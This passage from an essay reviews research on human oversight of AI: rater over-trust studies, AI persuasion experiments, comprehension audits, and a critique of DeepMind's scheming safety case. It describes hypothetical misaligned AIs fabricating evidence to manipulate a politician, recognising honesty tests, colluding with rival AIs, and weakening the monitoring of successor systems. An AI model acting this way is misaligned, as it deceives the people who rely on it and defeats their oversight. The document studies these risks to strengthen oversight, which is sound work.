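Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, proposed tests of this kind on tasks that specialists can do but that neither current models nor unaided non-specialists can. Their two examples were MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions on many subjects, and the QuALITY reading questions with a time limit. Participants who could chat with an unreliable language model before answering did substantially better than the model alone and than they had done unaided. The average result matches what the freedom-to-ignore argument predicts, but some participants may still have given up right answers.

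Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to criticise summaries by imitating written examples. The criticisms helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that human writers had planted to mislead readers. Larger models wrote more helpful criticisms, even of their own summaries, whose flaws were harder to find. But the paper's measurements also suggest that large models may detect flaws that they don't mention, so a rater can't assume that an answer is sound just because a model reports none.

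*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested AI critics that help people review computer code. On code with naturally occurring model mistakes, people preferred the AI critic's comments to a human reviewer's in 63% of cases. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and they found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called flawless. They also reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead people into mistakes they might otherwise have avoided. Teams of a person and a critic caught about as many bugs as critics working alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. In this case, people used their freedom to ignore advice well, rejecting some of the false alarms.

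### The Google DeepMind fact-checking study

Jain and colleagues measured over-trust directly, using 1,918 sentences from replies Google's chatbot had given to real users. Three trained fact-checkers had marked each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and the majority's mark counted as the right answer.

The assistant, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, divides a sentence into separate claims, searches the web, picks out verbatim quotes, explains what they show and gives a verdict. For a sentence calling strawberries a good source of vitamin C, for example, it checks whether they contain the vitamin and whether the amount is a large share of what an adult needs. The team ran the assistant 50 times on every sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They took the most common verdict as the AI's answer and the share of runs that agreed with it as the AI's confidence.

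The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and individual raters recruited online were right 75.1% of the time without help. But the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, which was worse than the raters, on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. Jain and colleagues wanted to know whether an assistant could still help people with these sentences.

The study compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 raters each. One group worked unaided, and each of the others saw a different selection from the assistant's output. The instructions told assisted raters that the assistant made mistakes and that they should use its information only as far as they thought it valid.

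| What raters saw | Right overall | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the assistant | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's own accuracy.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 15 points more accurate than unaided raters on sentences the AI got right, and about 16 points less accurate on those it got wrong. These effects mostly cancelled out, so overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups. Raters also over-trusted the assistant to a statistically significant degree when it added its confidence to the reasoning and verdict, and when it showed only a verdict and its confidence. Raters who saw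 a verdict alone, or reasoning without a verdict, did somewhat worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI got wrong, but this could have been chance.

Showing raters search results and quotes together, without a conclusion, was the only form of help that significantly raised overall accuracy. It improved ratings where the AI was right and did not measurably worsen them where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues suggest that the quotes may have been useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results alone made no difference, although raters spent longest on them.

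One group saw two full reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. This simple form of debate caused no over-trust, much as debate kept judges from abandoning right answers in the COVID-19 study. But these raters were right only 64.9% of the time, and their accuracy did not improve even where the AI's own verdict was right. They may have stopped reading, since they had twice as much text as any other group. The model also had not been trained to argue for both sides.

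### Raters who were free to ignore the assistant

The freedom-to-ignore argument wrongly assumes that real people will fall back on their unaided decision when the advice is bad. These raters could do so, and the instructions encouraged it, but they still did much worse than unaided raters when they saw a wrong verdict with the reasoning behind it.

Good's theorem is about averages, so it allows for some mistakes, and raters who saw the full report did come out slightly ahead on average. But that average depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If raters respond as they did here, the full report lowers their accuracy once the assistant is wrong on more than about 47% of the sentences they see. A misaligned assistant could choose which sentences to be wrong about, and raters who can't tell would follow it.

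A later wave of the same study drew raters from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Unaided, they were right 74.1% of the time on the 280 difficult sentences. Those who saw the full report with the assistant's confidence were right only 70.0% of the time, a statistically significant drop. The assistant's confidence on these sentences was never above 62%, which gave raters who saw the report a reason to be careful. Search results and quotes no longer helped the practised raters, but did not make them less accurate.

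Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the over-trust. Jain and colleagues offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if at least 80% of their ratings were right. On the sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters scored 67.1% when offered the bonus and 61.4% when not. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did significantly worse on these sentences than those who worked unaided.

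### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a review that AI agents update as new experiments appear, gives a gap of 0.35, with an interval from 0.18 to 0.52. The agents also select the experiments and extract the numbers, with very little human involvement, so the estimate depends on how well they do this.

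Neither figure refutes the freedom-to-ignore argument, because both compare assisted humans with the better of the human and the AI, not with the unaided human. In the DeepMind study, assisted raters did better than unaided ones over the full set of sentences, but worse than the AI alone. A developer may therefore question the need for human raters even when an assistant improves their decisions.

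Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone in experiments where people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. A developer could therefore ask people only about cases they are likely to judge better than the AI.

### Dividing the cases between people and AI

In *hybridisation*, developers accept the AI's verdict when its confidence is above some threshold and send the remaining cases to people. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at 62%, so raters judged only the 280 difficult sentences. With a majority vote among several unaided raters, overall accuracy was 89.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. When the raters saw search results and quotes, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

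These gains may be somewhat overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, and some raters in the 91.3% condition had practised in earlier experiments. With the practised raters of the later wave, hybridisation reached 90.3% accuracy without assistance and 90.5% with quotes, but fell to 88.9% with the full report and the AI's confidence.

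Hybridisation works by leaving most decisions to the AI alone. Raters never see the other 1,638 sentences, so the argument that they are free to ignore the AI doesn't apply there. The AI made about 236 errors in all, about 125 of them in these sentences. Those 125 made up roughly three quarters of the errors that remained in the arrangement that reached 91.3%.

For those cases to be safe, a developer would have to show that the AI is accurate enough when it is confident, and that its confidence will keep separating right verdicts from wrong ones, including on new kinds of question and after further training. The DeepMind team could measure the first because it had experts' answers. The second would be hard to trust with a misaligned AI. Confidence here means agreement among repeated runs, so a model that gave the same false verdict every time would score 100%, and no human would see the case.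 To detect such errors, a developer would also have to send people a random sample of the confident cases, and those people would have to be good enough to catch the mistakes.

Rishub Jain, one of the study's two lead authors, has since led two attempts to divide cases in this way across a wider range of tasks. In the first, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) collected answers from over 420 people to questions on science, factual knowledge, long texts and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of questions, and a majority of raters were right on 49.9%. Hybridisation reached 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this improvement from chance. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing couldn't have raised accuracy by much more than 8.9 percentage points.

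In the questions about deception, raters had to decide, for example, whether an AI system was pursuing a hidden aim. Here, GPT-5-mini's confidence was about as high when the model was wrong as when it was right, so it didn't help identify which cases needed a human rater. Developers have the most reason to want human raters on these questions.

The second attempt used material closer to the work of a safety team, such as AI agents' plans that might be dangerous. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 items. Groups of three unaided raters were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. Someone who always knew which of them to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, but no method of choosing between them was reliable. Shi and colleagues tried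 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and raters, and used hindsight to pick the best rule for choosing between the two sources in each. Even then, accuracy was on average 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the better source alone.

### Interfaces that might reduce over-trust

If people can't tell from confidence when the AI is wrong, they have to notice its errors themselves, and how an assistant presents its findings could help or hinder them. Shi and colleagues tested a display meant to discourage raters from deferring to the AI. Raters saw three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason, and didn't know which one the model preferred or how confident it was.

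Seeing the three answers made raters worse at correcting the model. On questions that Sonnet got wrong, groups of raters were right 36.7% of the time unaided and 20.6% with the three answers. Their overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% unaided and 61.7% with the answers) because they improved on the questions that Sonnet got right. In a set of questions about lying models, when the model's favourite was wrong and another of the three was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They couldn't see how the model ranked the answers, so they may have found the reasons for its favourite more convincing.

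The other method in the study split each task into parts. The assistant, this time Gemini, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. Raters' accuracy on questions that Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. In one dataset, the assistant filled in 96% of the parts, so raters mostly looked over its work. Unaided raters recognised 89.7% of the dangerous plans as unsafe, compared with 81.2% for raters given the three answers and 84.9% for raters given the divided task.

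These comparisons are weaker evidence than the DeepMind ones. Shi and colleagues say they can't show that the assistance caused the differences. They also sorted questions by whether the model answered them correctly on its own, which may not match the advice a rater saw. Still, with both methods, raters' accuracy fell by 14 to 16 points on questions the model got wrong, and a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the drop.

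Xu and colleagues had earlier tested a similar display with two answers, on questions where GPT-5-mini's confidence was low. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain was 17.4 points where the model was right and 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could have been chance. Xu and colleagues take this as evidence of over-reliance, but the assisted raters did no worse than unaided raters on the model's mistakes. The assistance failed to help them catch errors, which is a milder problem than over-trust.

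Their version of dividing a task into parts helped raters with long texts and web searches but not with detecting deception. In a conversation about gardening, for example, the model would split up the gardening advice. None of the parts covered whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously, so the raters never got to the question they were supposed to answer.

Showing raters evidence without a conclusion remains the most promising design, since it helped in the DeepMind study without causing over-trust. However, raters took much longer, and the benefit disappeared with practice. An assistant that chooses the quotes can also mislead raters with true ones, as Armstrong's ministers could mislead their king. Raters in the DeepMind study could open the full search results, which gave some protection against this, but the assistant had also chosen the searches.

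Shi and colleagues also recommend asking people for their own judgement before showing them any advice, which earlier research suggests can reduce over-reliance. This may not be enough when the adviser argues for an answer. Judges in the COVID-19 study also gave a first answer, and consultants still talked many of them out of correct ones.

### Whether involving people makes manipulation easier

An assistant that misleads raters this much by mistake might mislead them far more if it tried to. Bridgers, Jain and colleagues faced a version of this objection when they presented their work on a forum for AI alignment researchers. They had argued that people will always have something to contribute to oversight because people are, by definition, more accurate than AI about human values.

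A commenter called Charlie disagreed. He wrote that people answer the same question differently in different contexts, and that their conclusions shift with what they happen to have read or how someone frames an argument. He also pointed out that a committee reviewing an AI's proposal is a physical system, so a sufficiently capable AI could predict the committee's decision and use the prediction as its feedback without the committee meeting. Charlie thought this would be safer, because human control is more exposed to manipulation in the physical world than when it is built into the AI's own decision-making.

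Replying for the authors, Bridgers granted that people can be wrong about their own values. She meant only that nothing counts as a human value unless humans hold it, and Charlie accepted this. But she asked how anyone would know that the AI's predictions were accurate. People would have to keep checking, because values change and an AI might behave differently once it is in use. She agreed that human control carries risks, but said that giving it up entirely does too. She also noted that the authors' argument is mainly about training, evaluation and monitoring, and less about real-time decisions.

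The rater studies support Charlie's premise, since people followed wrong verdicts that nobody had designed to deceive them. His remedy, a predicted committee, is less convincing. An AI can't bribe such a committee or control what its members read beforehand, but Carey's objection to Christiano's similar approval-directed agent applies here too. An AI that searches for a proposal the predicted committee would approve may find one that would have fooled the real committee.

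Bridgers asks who checks the predictions, but the checkers would probably need AI help themselves. She sketches how this might work when people write principles for an AI to follow. They deliberate over a series of questions, the AI drafts principles from their answers, and they criticise the draft. The AI can then push back on criticisms that seem inconsistent with their earlier answers. This might expose real confusions or talk people out of correct objections. In the DeepMind study, raters' accuracy on the AI's mistakes fell most when they saw its reasoning along with its verdict, and an AI that pushes back would give people both.

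## Leaders and developers who come to depend on AI advice

Raters in an experiment judge one sentence or plan at a time, and the researchers already know the right answers. A minister or a head of research may work with the same AI adviser for months without learning what would have happened if she had decided differently. She makes every decision and can reject any recommendation, but checking advice takes time, and some of her rivals don't check theirs.

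### A false claim from a trusted adviser

*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026) describes a hypothetical politician whose AI is trying to turn her against a longtime aide. The AI tells her that he is secretly undermining her, and her chief of staff mentions that he has hardly been at work. The AI also fabricates a think tank report that describes his foreign policy advice as consistently poor. She receives emails demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore, some from constituents and some synthetic. When she asks the AI for evidence on the other side, it shows her the worst counterarguments available.

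She has good reason to believe the AI. It is her most capable adviser, and when she once dismissed its concerns about an infrastructure bill, her state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Its claim about her aide resembles its earlier surprising claims, which were all true, so nothing prompts her to check this one. The essay argues that it is a mistake to picture an AI persuader as a salesman. Trusting the AI will nearly always be in her interest, and the exception will be hard to notice.

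An adviser that shapes several of a leader's sources can mislead her even if she weighs evidence correctly. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 5% chance that an aide is disloyal, then hears six reports that are each twice as likely if he is disloyal as if he is loyal. If the reports are independent, they raise the probability to 77%. If all six come from the same AI, they should count as no more than one report, which would raise it to at most about 10%. Good's theorem doesn't rule out this error, because she is wrong about how the adviser selects what she hears.

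The author also expects people who distrust AI to move more slowly and lose out to those who trust it. This could happen even where distrust is the better policy. Suppose one agency follows its AI's advice unchecked and makes 100 decisions a month, while another checks everything, catches every lie and makes 80. Each decision based on sound advice gains 1, but one recommendation in 1,000 is a lie, and following it loses 500. In the long run, the careful agency gains about 80 a month and the trusting one about 50. But there is a 55% chance that the trusting agency receives no lies in its first six months, in which case it would be 120 ahead and anyone comparing the two then would copy the wrong one.

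### Three objections and how well the replies work

Slow adoption by governments would limit AI's influence, but according to the essay, adoption is already under way. In January 2026, for example, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the chatbot Grok would join Google's AI on the Pentagon's network. This shows that officials have access to AI advice, but not that they follow it against their own judgement.

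People also resist changing beliefs they have reasons to keep. The author replies that an AI can fit most claims to what the politician in the story already believes and present them as good for her re-election. This reply is the weakest part of the argument, because she has years of her own evidence about her aide and a lot to lose by dismissing him wrongly. Her general incentive to trust the AI may not outweigh those reasons when she knows him better than the AI does.

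Finally, somebody might expose the lie. The author doubts this would be enough, citing tobacco executives who long maintained that smoking was safe. But the executives profited from saying so, whether or not they believed it, and the public eventually learned the truth. A better reply is that the AI decides what she reads and can summarise its critics uncharitably.

A rival AI could also expose the lie, but the two AIs might collude, or nobody might have set up a way for one to check the other. Even if they argued in front of her, she might assume one of them had made an ordinary mistake. The experiments on debate are more encouraging, since far fewer judges gave up a right answer when a second adviser could object.

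The essay assumes that an AI outperforms people at every job they can do remotely, that it is trying to deceive them, and that no one has taken precautions against it. The essay claims only that such an AI could persuade most people of something slightly outside normal opinion. It suggests precautions such as governments not giving all copies of an AI a shared memory, and outside researchers publicising the lies they catch. The author is sceptical of training the AI to seek the truth, because an AI that still deceives people after safety training has already resisted similar training.

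### AI against skilled human persuaders

Current systems persuade better than skilled people, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

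The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives average shifts in points, relative to people who chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
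| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from a slightly different analysis, which puts its lead over the debaters before coaching at 6.0. The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations, but it didn't improve their results by a statistically significant amount. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had a higher estimated effect than the AI.

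The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it supplies. Debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human length and speed, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far people's opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

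Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. This is a problem for the freedom-to-ignore argument, since people can't selectively reject false claims if they can't tell which ones are false. Asking an adviser to be brief would help a little, but the AI limited to short messages still persuaded people about as much as the coached debaters did.

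In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence.

### What the experiments show about expert decision-makers

The experts in these experiments did the persuading, and the people they persuaded were paid online participants with little at stake and no duty to get the answer right. A minister deciding on a policy would have staff, documents and time to ask somebody else. The results also don't measure over-trust. The policy questions had no agreed right answer, so a participant who moved ten points towards a proposal may have been misled or may have learned something.

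Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. But this 1.6-point difference is small, and knowing more than other survey participants takes far less expertise than being a specialist.

The effects also faded. In a follow-up survey, typically ten months later, the AI's average effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect on a new donation had disappeared after about four and a half months. This should reassure someone who can wait before deciding, but not a leader who acts the same afternoon. Her AI adviser can also return to the subject every day, and the experiments don't show whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

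Hackenburg and colleagues tested strangers who met once, and they note that people who are already known and trusted may be more persuasive. The essay about misaligned AI describes an adviser with a long and useful record. If familiarity and trust also make AI advisers more persuasive, the experiments may understate the influence of one that a leader has relied on for years.

### AI companies that supervise their own AI

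AI companies may be among the first institutions to depend on AI advice for their most important work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

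The measure uses a scale of automation from the research organisation Epoch AI. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a human supervises, corrects its course and approves the results. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The 26% measures who does the work. A human still formally approves all of it but, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, the definition doesn't require her to understand what she approves.

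People still appear to choose most of what gets done. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examined about 400,000 sessions with Claude's coding tool and found that people typically made most of the planning decisions, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. A harmful change to a program could come entirely from the decisions Claude made.

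The volume of work makes careful approval harder. The Decoder reports that human code review has become the new bottleneck at Anthropic. Bodkin and colleagues think that AI output could overwhelm human supervisors by its volume long before it becomes too difficult for experts to understand. They quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who says he barely looks at raw code anymore.

Bodkin and colleagues studied public code from 224 organisations to see whether reviewers are paying less attention. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output rose by 183%. Human comments per line of code fell to 36% of their earlier level where there was evidence of AI use, and to 46% where there was none. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, comments per line would fall to about 35%, so reviewers may be working as hard as before but giving each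 line less attention. Comments are also an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer can read code carefully and have nothing to say. The study covers public projects, which may differ from the companies' private work.

### Losing the ability to decide alone

Relying on an adviser can also make people worse at deciding without one. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Using AI impaired their understanding of the library and their ability to read and debug code, and on average it didn't make them significantly faster. When Anthropic studied its own engineers, some worried about losing deeper technical competence or becoming less able to supervise Claude's output.

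The guarantee in the freedom-to-ignore argument weakens as a person's skills decline. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of serious bugs alone and 90% with an assistant. After two years of relying on it, she catches only 50% alone. If the assistant then became so much worse that she caught only 60% with it, she would still do better with it than without it, but worse than before she ever used it.

Companies may struggle to measure their dependence on AI advice by surveying staff. METR (2026), which evaluates advanced AI systems, reviewed a risk report by Anthropic that relied partly on a survey of how employees use its models. METR concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its reasons included the sample size, the framing of the questions, and the difficulty of answering such questions accurately.

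### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors pick a piece of research or software and question the staff responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The staff get short notice and may use AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions. No one has to know everything, as long as someone among them can explain each important part.

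The auditors expect the team to thoroughly understand the design, the code and the decisions behind them, and to know the results well. If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly can lose its authority to release anything.

Auditing a sample may be enough to reveal a widespread problem. If a fraction $f$ of projects would fail and auditors pick $n$ at random, their chance of finding at least one failure is

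$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If a quarter of projects are failing, 17 random audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 5% are failing, it takes 90 audits to get the same chance. Random audits are therefore poor at finding the one project that nobody understands, and Bodkin and colleagues suggest using warning signs, such as a fall in human review, to choose what to audit.

Bodkin and colleagues also respond to several objections. Staff might cram for the meeting, so auditors give little notice and ask what people understood when they approved the work. Auditors who depend on the company for money or access might be lenient, so someone other than the company should choose them. Competition might lead companies to weaken the audits, and they think legal requirements would be the strongest protection against this. Nobody has yet tried the method at a leading AI company. Bodkin and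 colleagues propose a pilot of about 22 audits, which would take two auditors three months.

Audits would make it harder to approve work without reading it, but they don't show that people would notice deliberate sabotage. A team might understand a program well and still miss one altered line. Staff are also reasonably exempt from explaining why a model behaves as it does, because nobody can yet do this reliably, but a model's hidden goals would fall within that exemption. And if staff learned how the code works from the AI that wrote it, they could pass the audit with a mistaken understanding, unless the auditors had examined the code closely enough to catch the mistake.

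Bodkin and colleagues consider scalable oversight a complement to audits, but they say there is no documented case of a leading AI company using protocols such as debate in production. Companies may use methods they haven't published. Still, the results on debate and assisted rating come from experiments and provide little evidence about how well companies supervise their AI systems today.

### A safety case that relies on human oversight

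Google DeepMind has published a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) for using its model Gemini 2.5 Pro internally. DeepMind argues that a misaligned model would need some awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a highly skilled human to cause severe harm, and that tests show Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks what it would need. The stealth requirement depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasons that ordinary supervision has prevented all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar supervision would need similar skill.

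Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, challenge this reasoning. They say the safety case doesn't specify who reviews the model's work, how quickly they can intervene, or who can shut the model down. An AI can act faster than an employee and produce more than people can read, and copies of it may all make the same mistake. Companies also have financial reasons to supervise it less. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions undetected 35% to 56% of the time.

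The reviewers give examples of severe harm that happened under ordinary human oversight. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent millions of orders to the market in 45 minutes. These accidents show that a single approved change can do enormous damage, but not that a saboteur could reliably get such a change approved. Knight Capital's loss also falls short of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm.

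Their objection about the future is harder to answer. If AI systems help write the code that monitors later AI systems, a misaligned model could weaken the supervision of its successors. Barrett and colleagues claim that DeepMind hasn't justified relying on human oversight to prevent severe harm from Gemini, not that Gemini will cause such harm. They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it only as research.

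### Deference as a safety argument

Comprehension audits are meant to keep people able to judge AI advice. Developers might instead accept that people can no longer judge it and argue that following it is safe anyway. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind of argument deference and lists it among four kinds that a developer could make. The argument is that people should accept an AI system as safe because credible AI advisers judge it to be safe, and it is intended for systems much more powerful than today's. The other three kinds are that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, and that it can be trusted not to cause one.

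This argument holds even if no one ever ignores the advice, so it depends entirely on what makes an adviser credible. A good record can show that an adviser is competent, but it can't distinguish an honest adviser from one that tells the truth until it would gain by lying, because both would have the same record up to that point. A developer who starts out thinking the honest kind is nine times as likely as the other should still think so after a thousand sound recommendations.

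Tests that tempt the adviser to lie could distinguish honest advisers from dishonest ones. Suppose the odds that an adviser is honest start at 9 to 1, and a dishonest adviser would lie in one such test out of five. If the adviser passes 20 independent tests, the odds that it is honest rise to about 780 to 1. But a dishonest adviser that could recognise the tests would pass them all, so the odds would stay at 9 to 1.

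The more harm a mistake would do, the more credible an adviser needs to be. In the earlier example of approving plans, a one-in-four chance that the adviser was honest made it worth following, because approving an unsafe plan meant a loss of only 3. If the loss is 300, the probability that the adviser is honest has to be more than 99.2%, so odds of 780 to 1 would be enough but 9 to 1 would be too low. Approving a powerful new AI system could do far more harm than that, so the evidence for the adviser's honesty would have to be correspondingly stronger.

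A second opinion from an AI with the same training would add little. Bodkin and colleagues hold that human oversight should remain required for AI systems that improve themselves until somebody makes a strong safety case for doing without it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can disregard or override the output. Overseers must also be able to understand what the system can and can't do, and to remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These further requirements imply that the power to override may not be enough. However, Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't specify clearly how much an overseer has to understand.

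Awareness of automation bias may not help much either. Google DeepMind's raters knew that the assistant made mistakes, and many still followed its wrong verdicts. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. It proposes judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an override button would be ineffective if nobody had the time or knowledge to use it.

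Gaube and colleagues also recommend spreading oversight across several people. In a hospital, for example, a radiologist might correct an AI's report on one patient, a developer might look for errors that build up over many patients, and a compliance officer could order retraining. It is then less important for one person to catch every mistake immediately, but the developer and the compliance officer can act only after some patients have received wrong reports.

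The EU has postponed these duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now take effect on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover.
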